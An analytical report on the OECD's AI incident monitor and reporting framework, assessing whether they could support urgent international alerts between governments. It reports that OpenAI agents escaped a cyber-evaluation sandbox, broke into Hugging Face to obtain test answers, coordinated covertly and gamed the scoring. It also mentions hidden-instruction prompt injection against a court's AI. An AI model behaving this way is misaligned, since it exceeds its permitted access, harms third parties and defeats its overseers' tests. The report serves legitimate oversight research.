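# The OECD's AI incident monitor and reporting framework as a starting point for international alerts

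## What has the OECD built, and what does an international alert need?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation that compares how governments handle shared problems, from tax to schooling, and drafts standards they can adopt. Since 2023 it has produced two public tools for tracking harm from artificial intelligence. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is an online database that software fills from news reports. The common reporting framework is a 29-item format for describing an AI incident, so that a report from one country makes sense in another.

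Both tools help policymakers learn from past events. In an emergency, a government needs a way to tell others, within hours, that something has gone wrong and may reach them next. Neither tool does this, and the OECD did not build them for it. They are still a reasonable place to start because they supply a shared vocabulary and a growing record of cases. How much they could contribute to international alerts depends partly on the OECD itself.

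### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

A Council governs the OECD, with one representative from each member country and one from the European Union. By the OECD's count, more than 300 committees and similar bodies under the Council develop standards, assess data and review policies. A Secretariat of more than 3,500 people, including economists, lawyers and statisticians, supports them. Typically a committee plans an analysis, the Secretariat writes it, and the members review it and agree to its release.

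The OECD's Digital Policy Committee is responsible for AI, as is its Working Party on AI Governance since March 2022. The working party's delegates are mostly the national officials in charge of AI policy. The OECD lists their tasks as analysing national policies, supervising data work, looking ahead to new technologies and exchanging experience, all to help governments apply the OECD AI Principles of 2019. None of the listed tasks involves receiving or passing on urgent notices.

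The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began as a separate body from the OECD. France and Canada announced it in 2019, and it started work in 2020 with fifteen founding members. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with the two countries that was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a replacement failed. According to the concept note GPAI (2024), members extended the arrangement by six months and considered either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging with the OECD's own AI programme. They chose the merger, which the OECD (2024) announced at a summit in New Delhi in July 2024.

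GPAI now includes 46 countries and the EU, bringing together OECD members and several non-members, such as India, Brazil and Singapore. All take part on an equal footing. Their main working body, the Plenary, meets at least twice a year and decides by consensus, either at a meeting or by written procedure. Delegates receive documents three weeks before a meeting. A smaller Steering Group meets more often, perhaps monthly, but cannot take decisions. A report's outline goes to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary, which later receives the full text for approval.

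The concept note sets a lighter procedure for online databases. Members comment on the Secretariat's proposal before a database goes live. The Secretariat then updates the database and keeps the Plenary informed. So the OECD's slow approvals do not rule out fast routine work, provided members agreed to the routine beforehand.

### From an expert group to a reporting format

The OECD's work on AI incidents began in November 2022, when the Secretariat gave the Working Party a concept note on a common way to report them. In January 2023 the OECD set up an expert group to settle definitions and a reporting format, and to build a monitor that would test them on real events. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Incidents*, the group met online every four to five weeks and had four co-chairs, two from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one each from the European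 Commission and a Slovenian research institute.

A beta version of AIM was running by November 2023. At the launch, the OECD said it had built the monitor to supply evidence for policy and regulation and to inform the reporting format that would follow. The OECD's *AI Incidents* calls the monitor a "reality check" on the definitions and says it is not the final product. Three years later, AIM's public page still carries the beta label.

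The definitions followed in May 2024, after a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. GPAI members approved the common reporting framework by written procedure on 13 December 2024, and the OECD published it in February 2025, a little over two years after the concept note. That is quick for an international standard, and the definitions are probably more widely accepted because so many delegations argued over them. But this timetable is little evidence of how the OECD would handle a message that must go out within hours.

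The OECD's incident monitor (AIM) and its reporting framework are not yet connected in practice. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, expected AIM to accept outside reports in the new format, which would be the format's first real trial. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes that submission process as still under development.

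### Incidents and hazards

The definitions come from two OECD officials, Karine Perset and Luis Aranda, who drafted them with the expert group. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, separate harm that has happened from harm that might. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

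- injury or other damage to people's health, mental health included;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* opens with a woman who lost a lot of money because she believed that the actor Brad Pitt had contacted her. She was dealing with a deepfake, an AI-made likeness of a real person. The scam is an AI incident even though the AI system did not malfunction, because "use" in the definition includes deliberate misuse, and Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property.

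An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident but has not. Recent examples involve AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 OECD blog post by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, cites agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google that escaped their developers' test environments. Such an escape is a hazard if the developer stops the agent before it damages anything, but it becomes an incident if the agent breaks into a hospital's records, for example. Near misses, events that almost caused harm and show a weakness others may share, also count as hazards.

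These definitions are deliberately wide. They cover copyright violations in training data as well as power grid failures, and small harms that accumulate slowly as well as sudden large ones. Perset and Aranda add grades of severity, up to an "AI disaster" that may overwhelm a society's ability to cope, but they let each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious. That freedom made agreement easier and does little harm to research. In an emergency, however, it could mean that two governments assess the same event and only one considers it serious enough to alert others.

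### Monitoring, reporting, alerting and responding

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop on 14 May, separates three activities by their purpose, their timing, the direction in which information flows and the people involved. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments for the purpose of learning. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority, usually from a company, within a set period after the event. People often use the term more broadly, for everything that happens after an AI system goes wrong. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it in real time.

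The same four questions can be used to classify monitoring and alerts, which the slides don't define. Monitoring has the same purpose and timing as information sharing, but nobody has to contribute because the monitoring body collects what is already public. An alert is as urgent as a response, and one government or an international body sends it to other governments.

| | Purpose | Timing | Direction | Main actors |
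|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Evidence and learning | Continuous, once news is public | From public sources to any reader | A collecting body such as the OECD |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After the event, within a set period | One way, usually company to authority | Companies and regulators |
| Alert | Warning others in time to act | At once, often on incomplete facts | Government or international body to governments | National contact points |
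| Response | Containment and repair | Real time, once someone has identified the incident | Back and forth | Technical teams and affected parties |

Suppose an AI agent sold in thirty countries starts deleting patient files at a hospital in one of them. The developer tells the national regulator (incident reporting). The regulator's government warns the other twenty-nine governments that their hospitals may run the same agent (an alert). Hospitals switch the agent off and restore their files (response). A few days later, the press coverage appears in AIM, the OECD's incident monitor (monitoring). Each step can succeed while the others fail. For example, a regulator may receive a prompt and complete report but have no means, or no legal permission, to tell anyone abroad.

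The common mistakes listed in NIST's slides include assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond, and setting a reporting deadline too short for thorough analysis. Avoiding short deadlines makes sense for reports, but an alert that waits for thorough analysis will often arrive after the damage. A system that needs both reports and alerts would do better with a short first notice and a full report later.

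The common reporting framework belongs in the second row of the table but covers only part of that row. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, which incidents count, whether harm must already have happened, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what follows a report. In the OECD framework, Perset and colleagues mainly specify the data a report should contain. They let each country decide whether to make reporting compulsory and how to respond, and they offer no guidance on corrective action. An alert would fall under the last choice, what follows a report, which the OECD has not yet specified.

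### The parts of an alert system

An alert system between governments needs seven things.

1. A commitment to notify: without one, a government that fears embarrassment or commercial loss can stay silent, and the others hear of the danger from the press or from their own victims.
2. An escalation threshold, the rule that decides which incidents warrant an alert: without one, officials either send so much that recipients stop reading, or argue about a case while it spreads.
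3. Contact points: without a named office in each country that answers at any hour, the message lands with someone who has no authority to act on it.
4. A short message format: without one, the sender loses time deciding what to write, and the recipients lose more working out what it means for them.
5. A secure channel: without one, a warning about an unrepaired weakness also reaches people who would exploit it, and senders who know this will leave out the useful details.
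6. A way to verify: without one, a single forged or mistaken message can set off costly measures in dozens of countries, and the next true one meets disbelief.
7. Staff on duty: without them, an alert that arrives on Friday evening waits until Monday.

Public health has the best-known model for the first two. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a state must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza that infects people. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Three kinds of event trigger escalation in their scheme, before anyone has confirmed harm: an AI system helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system; or a developer loses control of its system. They argue that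 early triggers are justified where there is little time to intervene, where severe and irreversible harm is likely, and where no single party can see both the danger and its effects.

Other events go through a series of tests on factors such as severity, spread across borders and links to earlier cases. The result is one of three verdicts: "escalate" for events that need international coordination, "alert" for those that warrant support or shared information, and "discard". Escalate and alert would both produce a notice to other governments. When Gomez and colleagues ran ten documented cases through the scheme, five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. One of the discards was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they had listed as a near miss involving a weapon of mass destruction. Ten hand-picked cases cannot give an error rate, but they do show that a threshold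 written by specialists, with near misses expressly in mind, can still exclude the sort of event that most people would want it to catch.

Gomez and colleagues argue that a threshold depends on agreed definitions, and that definitions are useful only if somebody has the data to apply them. The OECD has done much of the work on definitions and some of the work on data, but it has not tried to set a threshold. Anyone who writes one for AI alerts will probably borrow the OECD's terms, and will then have to decide what "serious" means, which the OECD left to each country.

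The US government's CRITIC system is a precedent for the channel. It carries urgent intelligence over a secure network and automatically puts it ahead of other traffic. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes an adapted version for reports of dangerous AI capabilities, with drills to practise its use. The priority rule matters as much as the encryption, because an urgent message that waits behind routine ones may be read too late. CRITIC serves one government with one chain of command, though. For an international version, states that do not fully trust one another would have to agree on who runs the network and who can read its messages.

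Contact points may be the easiest part to find, since computer security teams already have them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their capacity to exchange warnings about AI risk, checks whether a country's computer emergency team belongs to an international network such as FIRST or its Asia-Pacific counterpart, APCERT. It separately checks whether the country has signed an information-sharing arrangement that explicitly covers AI. Both checks are needed because a team that can reach its foreign counterparts at any hour about a computer virus may have no mandate to call them about a chatbot that gives instructions for making a nerve agent.

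## How does the monitor turn news into incident records?

AIM, the OECD's incident monitor, gets its news from Event Registry, a platform that collects articles from around the world and groups those about the same happening into "events". Event Registry tags each event with the concepts its articles mention, and AIM takes only the events with AI-related tags, such as machine learning, generative AI, self-driving car or facial recognition. Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, the Slovenian team that helped to build AIM, describe the system as fully automatic in their 2024 paper *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*.

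The OECD has given three different accounts of how much news the monitor takes in. When the monitor launched in 2023, the OECD counted 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day. In its current methodology, it reports 150,000 articles a day. An older methodological note, *Event Registry data*, gives the same number for articles in English alone. Somebody may have confused sources with articles, but the OECD does not explain the difference.

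### From articles to a record

Since November 2024, AIM has used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to select and describe events. All of them come from OpenAI. In the OECD's methodology, the work goes as follows:

1. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads Event Registry's summary of each event and discards those that seem to have nothing to do with incidents or hazards.
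2. A larger model, GPT-4o, reads the remaining summaries and labels each event an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The same two models label every article in the event separately, this time from the article's own text. The most common label becomes the event's label. If no article counts as an incident or a hazard, AIM drops the event.
4. Another model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. It writes a title and a summary, and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm, the severity and who was affected.
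5. AIM compares the new summary with those already in the database and merges records that appear to describe the same event.

The small model saves money, since most AI news is about products and investments. But any event it wrongly discards never reaches the larger model.

The vote among articles can be close. In April 2025, news outlets reported that two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, made up facts more often than earlier ones. AIM's record, the OECD's *OpenAI’s New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025), classes this as a hazard. Of the first 28 articles in the record, 13 are labelled "hazard", 11 "incident" and four "complementary information", a category missing from the published method. Most of the articles report the same test results, so the split comes largely from the classifier, which sometimes treated a false answer as harm in itself and sometimes only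 as a risk of harm. Four of the 28 articles belong to a different story, about people using the models to work out where a photo was taken, and three of those are labelled "incident". Without these four articles, "hazard" would have led by four instead of two.

A policymaker using thousands of records for research can tolerate some errors of this kind, but they matter much more if a single label decides whether an official in another country gets a call at night.

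The merging step relies on embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that stands for a text, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. AIM compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides this sum by the lists' lengths, so only their direction counts. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way and close to 0 for lists that have nothing in common. For each new summary, AIM finds the ten closest existing ones and uses o3-mini to check whether any of them is about the same event. If none is, AIM creates a new record.

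### How many records, and how accurate?

The OECD reports that AIM analyses about 1,000 AI events a day. On the same page, it says this yields "around 10" incidents or hazards a day and, a few lines later, "on average 30".

The size of the database is weak evidence for a rate of about ten new records a day rather than thirty. The OECD's *AIM* list held about 14,857 incidents and hazards in mid-May 2026, including events as far back as 2014. Thirty a day since the start of November 2024 would have produced about 16,700, more than the whole database, while ten a day would have produced about 5,600, which is consistent with the total. The higher figure could still be right for recent months, or for events counted before merging. On 14 May 2026 the list had 14 records from the previous day.

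AIM's accuracy is harder to establish. Before November 2024, it used RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, which Event Registry trained on 766 examples of AI incidents and 996 similar examples that were not incidents. The model looked for sentences in which an incident linked two named things, such as Tesla and its Autopilot software. According to the OECD, 89% of the examples it flagged in tests were AI incidents (its precision), and it found 90% of the incidents in the test set (its recall). It did much worse at naming the type of harm, with a precision of 57%.

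The OECD's methodology has no such figures for the current method. An LLM that reads whole articles probably understands them better than a model that looked at single sentences, but outsiders can't check by how much. In a comparable project, MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, an LLM rates the severity of cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from people's submissions. Its developers report that the LLM's ratings agree with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The OECD could run the same kind of test on a few hundred AIM records. It is already putting its older entries through the new pipeline so that the whole database follows one method.

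### How long does a record take?

AIM's pipeline runs once a day and processes events that are one to four days old, although the OECD describes AIM as tracking incidents in real time. The deliberate delay gives outlets time to cover a story and Event Registry time to group the articles.

If the first article about an incident appears at noon on Monday, the earliest record would come at noon on Tuesday, after 24 hours, and the latest at noon on Friday, after 96 hours. The pipeline runs only once a day, so an event that turns a day old just after one run is not processed until the next. A delay of 24 to 48 hours is therefore probably normal if Event Registry groups the articles promptly. The OECD may instead count in calendar days. A story from late on Monday evening could then have a record early on Tuesday, while one from just after midnight at the start of Monday might not have a record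 until late on Friday, almost 120 hours later. AIM sometimes works at the fast end of this range, as at least one record, dated 25 July 2026, was online that same day.

A common benchmark for urgent notices is 24 hours, which is how long international health law gives a state to notify the World Health Organization after it has assessed a serious event. On the elapsed-time reading, AIM would take at least that long to produce anything. The full delay would be longer, because AIM's time is counted only from the first news article. A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shows how much time can pass before that article appears.

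| July 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | AI agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in on its website | 5 |
| 20 | Date of AIM's earliest known record | 9 |
| 21 | OpenAI says its own models were responsible | 10 |
| 22 | The AI Incident Database creates its entry | 11 |

The AI Incident Database inferred the start date from the company's account. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". A 24-hour deadline starting at detection would therefore have expired by 17 July at the latest, three days before the date on AIM's first record, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026).

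AIM was about as fast as other public trackers. Its first record has the same date as a trade press report, *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026). Thailand's national cyber agency posted its notice, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (ThaiCERT, 2026), a day later, and the editors of the AI Incident Database created their entry the day after that. AIM's record may have gone online later than its date, but most of the delay came earlier, while the facts were known only to the company or had appeared only on its website. A faster pipeline would save a day or two at most, so a government that wanted earlier warning would have to hear from the company directly.

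### One break-in, twelve records

AIM stops adding articles to an event after four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate event. For example, at least twelve AIM records covered the Hugging Face break-in between 20 July and 6 September 2026, either alone or together with related events.

Some of the extra records are reasonable. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) adds an official inquiry in Alabama, and its *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) adds an attack on a German programming site. Others look like failures of the merging step. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) are both dated 28 July. Their summaries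 differ on how many other companies the agents reached, which may be why the software kept them separate.

The records also give different dates for the attack. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates it to 11–13 July, which matches Hugging Face's account. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), a record dated one day later, puts the attack on 22 July, after the company had disclosed it.

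AIM writes a record's summary only once, when it adds the record, which makes corrections difficult. The 20 July summary describes an unnamed "autonomous AI agent". OpenAI identified its models as the source the next day, but that news went into a new record, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Someone who read only the first record would not learn whose agent it was. In an emergency, officials need one case number with a series of dated updates, so that everyone can see which facts are current and which have changed.

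### OpenAI's models sort the news about OpenAI

OpenAI's models classify every event in AIM, including those about OpenAI. Their classifications of the Hugging Face break-in show no obvious bias in the company's favor. At least five of the records that name OpenAI class the break-in as an incident. The 21 July record also classes it as disruption of critical infrastructure, a severe label for a break-in at a platform for sharing AI models.

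The OECD labelled its record *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated 31 July, a "hazard" on the grounds that no harm had yet occurred. But the record's summary reports breaches at Hugging Face and at Modal, a cloud computing company, and the OECD had classed the same breaches as an incident three days earlier.

That is weak evidence of favouritism, because AIM makes similar mistakes about other companies. In May 2026, the OECD listed a meeting between Ukraine's president and the head of Palantir, an American data company, as an incident, although nobody had reported any harm, according to the summary. It gave the same label to a Brazilian bank's use of AI to block fraudulent calls. It would be easy to test properly for bias by replacing OpenAI's name with another developer's in a few hundred articles, running them again, and counting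 the labels that change. The OECD's methodology does not report such a test.

Apart from any bias, the monitor could fail when governments most needed an alert, if an incident disabled OpenAI's models or gave an attacker control of them. AIM processes its data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so Microsoft may host the models, which could protect AIM from an outage at OpenAI. AIM would still depend on one developer's models, and a government would have some reason to distrust a reassuring label that an OpenAI model had put on an OpenAI incident, even if the label was correct. A system for urgent notices would need at least a second developer's model and a person with the authority to overrule both.

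Someone could also try to manipulate AIM by hiding instructions in a news article, since its models read text that outsiders write. One of AIM's records from May 2026 concerns two Brazilian lawyers who hid instructions in legal documents to influence a labour court's AI system. The OECD's published steps do not include a check for hidden instructions.

### What the OECD stands behind

The OECD says in its disclosures that it "does not independently verify" the information from news outlets, and that including an article is not an endorsement. It also asks readers not to report AIM's contents as the official views of the OECD or its member countries. In 2024, Grobelnik and colleagues suggested that AIM could later compare independent sources, screen for fake news and have people check entries. The published method still has no step for checking whether a story is true.

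These disclaimers suit a research tool, and they probably help AIM to work as quickly as it does, because the OECD can publish a record that embarrasses a member government without asking it to agree to the wording. But a health minister who is deciding whether to switch off an AI system in every hospital has to know who vouches for the alert, and nobody vouches for AIM's records. In practice, people use AIM as a reference. For example, the December 2026 post on escaped agents on the OECD's AI blog links to an AIM record from 8 October as background.

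AIM is still in beta, and the OECD now describes it more modestly. In May 2026, the OECD called it an "automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources", but by late September the description was "automated media discourse monitor". The new wording is more accurate because AIM measures press coverage, which is only a rough guide to what has happened.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports AIM, and Grobelnik and colleagues also acknowledge funding from the OECD and Slovenia's digital ministry and research agency. Such funding can pay for building a database, but a service with staff on duty every night would need a more permanent budget.

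The OECD has long planned to use sources other than the news. When it launched AIM in 2023, it expected the monitor to grow into a tool that pools standardised incident information from around the world. In 2025, it promised an "open submission model" for people from diverse backgrounds, but submissions have yet to open. The OECD also plans to include court rulings and regulators' decisions.

Open submissions would address the biggest delay in the Hugging Face case, because a company or researcher could report an incident before any journalist wrote about it. They would also include mistakes, forgeries and reports motivated by grudges that no editor had screened. The OECD would have to decide who checks submissions and how quickly, a decision it has so far avoided by relying on the press.

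## What does the monitor catch, and what does it miss?

AIM depends on the press, so it can record only what journalists have written about. It catches many harms that no company or government reported to any authority, but misses whatever they have kept to themselves. Its totals are also hard to interpret, because they rise when journalists pay more attention to AI as well as when AI does more harm.

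### A rising count and a falling share

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's records into 14 themes, including synthetic media (AI-made images, sound and video), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The OECD tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time and finds that some shares grow, some come and go, and some decline.

A category's share of incidents can fall even when the number of incidents in it rises. If privacy accounted for 30 of 100 records in one month and 60 of 300 in a later one, its share would fall from 30% to 20% while the number of privacy records doubled.

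In a speech in India four days after the paper came out, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said the media reported an average of 92 incidents and hazards a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, about 3.5 times as many (transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, 2026).

The 2025 average was just under 11 a day, close to the lower of the OECD's two figures for AIM's daily output. The higher figure, 30, fits late 2026 better, when the OECD's total rose from about 18,935 records around 10 November to about 19,660 on 5 December, or roughly 29 a day. Some of the new records may be older events that the OECD added while reprocessing its archive.

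Several things besides harm can push the count up. A simple formula separates them:

records = *E* × *p* × *c* × *r* + *F*

Here *E* is the number of harmful or hazardous events, *p* is the share of them that become public, and *c* is the share of public events that the press covers. *r* is the average number of AIM records per covered event, so duplicates raise it and omissions lower it. *F* is the number of records that describe no real event.

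Without measurements of these quantities, we cannot tell how much of the rise came from an increase in events. If we ignore *F* and assume that the press was twice as likely to cover an AI incident in 2025 as in 2022, and that AIM's newer software produced 20% more records per covered event, then the number of events would have grown by a factor of 3.5 / (2 × 1.2), or about 1.5. If the press was instead three times as likely, the number of events would hardly have changed. Harm probably did increase, since far more people used AI in 2025, but we cannot tell from Cormann's figures by how much.

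The OECD gives a more reassuring statistic on the front page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). It says incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". If the share fell over the same years in which the count rose 3.5 times, the amount of AI news must have grown by an even larger factor.

But the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI. A week with many product launches and investment deals lowers the share of AI news that reports incidents, even if AI is no safer. Road safety officials divide deaths by kilometres driven. The equivalent for AI would be something like hours of use or the number of systems in operation, and AI companies hold most of those figures.

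### Two days in December

The OECD's published method doesn't include a false positive rate for the current software, but AIM's front page gives some idea of what the records contain. On 5 December 2026, it showed 20 records from that day and the day before. AIM classed 12 of them as hazards and eight as incidents.

Three of the hazards are warnings from the head of the British intelligence service MI6, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Bill Gates. Another is Tesla's plan to offer self-driving worldwide by 2027. One record combines three separate stories about a Samsung robot, a Chinese proposal to stop people becoming too attached to robots, and a Chinese company's military robots.

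At least five of the 12 hazards stem from the same worry, that AI will help to break encryption. One concerns a fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, another a decision by Google and Mozilla to drop an encryption standard, and a third the cost of new encryption for banks. The other two describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin to below $50,000, but AIM's merging step failed to combine them.

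Most of these records arguably fit the OECD's definition of a hazard, which includes a "circumstance" in which the development of AI could plausibly lead to harm. But using the number of hazards to estimate how often something dangerous happened would give far too high a figure.

AIM also made an error in the other direction. In Taiwan, a scammer used AI-made photos to ask an 81-year-old man for money, and bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any. AIM classed this as an incident while describing the harm as "narrowly averted". Under the OECD's definitions, the case looks like a near miss and therefore a hazard. An analyst looking for near misses to see which safeguards had worked would not find it by searching only the hazards.

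The twenty records show that the hazard count mixes events with opinions about the future. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because there are so few of them and they come from a week when encryption dominated the news.

### Six hundred labour incidents, or 57

The AI Incident Database, which relies on human editors, is the obvious comparison for AIM. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tested how well the two collections answer a question a policymaker might ask: how does AI affect workers, particularly in the United States?

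AIM has a label for incidents that affect workers. On 1 August 2024, Ledford downloaded every American record with that label since January 2023 and got 600 incidents, with 6,744 news reports. The AI Incident Database had no such label, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents, searched the articles for seven terms, such as "hiring", "firing" and "worker death", and found 126 incidents. Ledford kept 57 in which AI had already contributed to harm or risk for people at work.

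| | AIM | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| How Ledford selected incidents | AIM's automatic "workers" label | Seven search terms, then manual review |
| Countries searched | United States | Whole database |
| Period searched | January 2023 to August 2024 | Whole database |
| Harm that had not happened yet | Included, 35% of incidents | Excluded |
| Incidents | 600 | 57 |

AIM's figures don't show that it catches ten times as much harm to workers, because 35% of the incidents concern future threats. That leaves about 390 incidents. AIM was still using its older software at the time, and in the OECD's tests 69% of that software's labels for affected groups were correct. If the same rate applied to workers, about 120 of the 390 would be mislabelled. The software also missed about a third of the correct labels in those tests, so AIM would have left out some real cases too.

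Ledford also excluded types of case that AIM may have counted, such as most deepfakes and the hiring and firing of staff at AI companies. The study does not report how many incidents appear in both collections, a number needed to estimate how many incidents both missed.

The comparison does show how hard it is to get a reliable answer from either source. All six incidents that Ledford found by searching for "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 found by searching for "compensation" did. In AIM, future threats made up 35% of the incidents involving workers, compared with 25% of the whole database, and the share reached 70% in arts and entertainment. This may partly reflect how newspapers write about jobs. Ledford warns that news-based trackers depend on how reporters frame the evidence and may over-represent some sectors.

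AIM also has more than six times as many incidents overall as the AI Incident Database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, against 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The difference is partly a real advantage, because software can go through far more news than volunteers can, and partly a result of AIM's tendency to create records for broad stories as well as the individual incidents in them.

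Pooling the databases doesn't solve this problem. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combines 9,705 entries from three collections, 7,027 of them from AIM, without removing incidents that appear in more than one. Keeping the repeats is acceptable for a study of how people respond to incidents, but it means the total is not a count of separate events.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* nevertheless treats even a database that overcounts some incidents as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. This reasoning is convincing for common, small harms such as scams, where each case in the news probably stands for many that nobody wrote about. It is less convincing for rare and spectacular events, which the press covers repeatedly. AIM has many separate records of the Hugging Face break-in, so a count of AI break-ins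 based on AIM could easily be too high.

### Whose incidents reach the news?

Press coverage also affects which companies and countries appear in the data. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US financial regulator. It warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. OpenAI was outside the main sample but was linked to more incidents than any company in it except Alphabet, Google's parent. That could be because OpenAI's products cause more harm, have more users, or interest journalists more.

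Harm that builds up slowly is also easy to miss. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot may do more damage than a single shocking conversation, but it rarely produces a specific event for a reporter to write about. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from AIM, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. The news, legal and regulatory reports behind them are mostly in English, so children in non-English-speaking countries are probably under-represented.

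AIM covers more than English-language news. One of the December records quotes a Chinese slang term for insider trading, and eight of the 20 concern countries or territories other than the United States and Britain, including Vietnam, Hungary and Brazil. But the OECD's methodology includes neither a breakdown of articles by language nor a test of whether the software classifies Hungarian news as accurately as American news.

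Local reporting matters even for crimes that follow the same pattern everywhere. In a roundup of cases from early 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) notes that scammers can use one template across borders but often imitate a person or institution trusted in a particular country. A monitor that didn't cover the local press would pick up such a scam only after it had reached a larger country.

Research on other disasters suggests how large these gaps can be. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites Eisensee and Strömberg's finding that a disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media. That figure can't be applied to AI incidents, and AIM reduces the problem by including local outlets. Still, a failure in a country with few reporters could go unnoticed for a long time, even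 if the same AI system were in use elsewhere.

Statistical methods could correct for some of this. Time reports that Mylius, a researcher working on a tool that sorts AI incidents, is developing a framework with the AI Incident Database and others that borrows techniques from disease surveillance. Epidemiologists have a similar problem because the number of confirmed cases depends on how many people get tested.

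### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach?

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test of a news monitor because it was serious and public, and investigators later reconstructed much of what happened. OpenAI (2026) reports that it was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced some safeguards so the test would show their full ability. The models escaped the isolated test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

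Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked for days to get the scoring software to accept it.

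| 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | The activity that led to the breach begins | No known outsider |
| 8 July | The main attack begins | No known outsider |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak | No known outsider, until Hugging Face detects it |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion | Hugging Face, but not who was responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | Law enforcement and readers of its website |
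| 20 July | Earliest known press reports, and the date of AIM's first record | The wider public |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | The public, in outline |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation | The public, in detail |

The dates for May and for the attack come from Fortune (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report and a talk by OpenAI staff at a security conference. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* mentions a 20 July report that is among the earliest press coverage, although an earlier article may exist.

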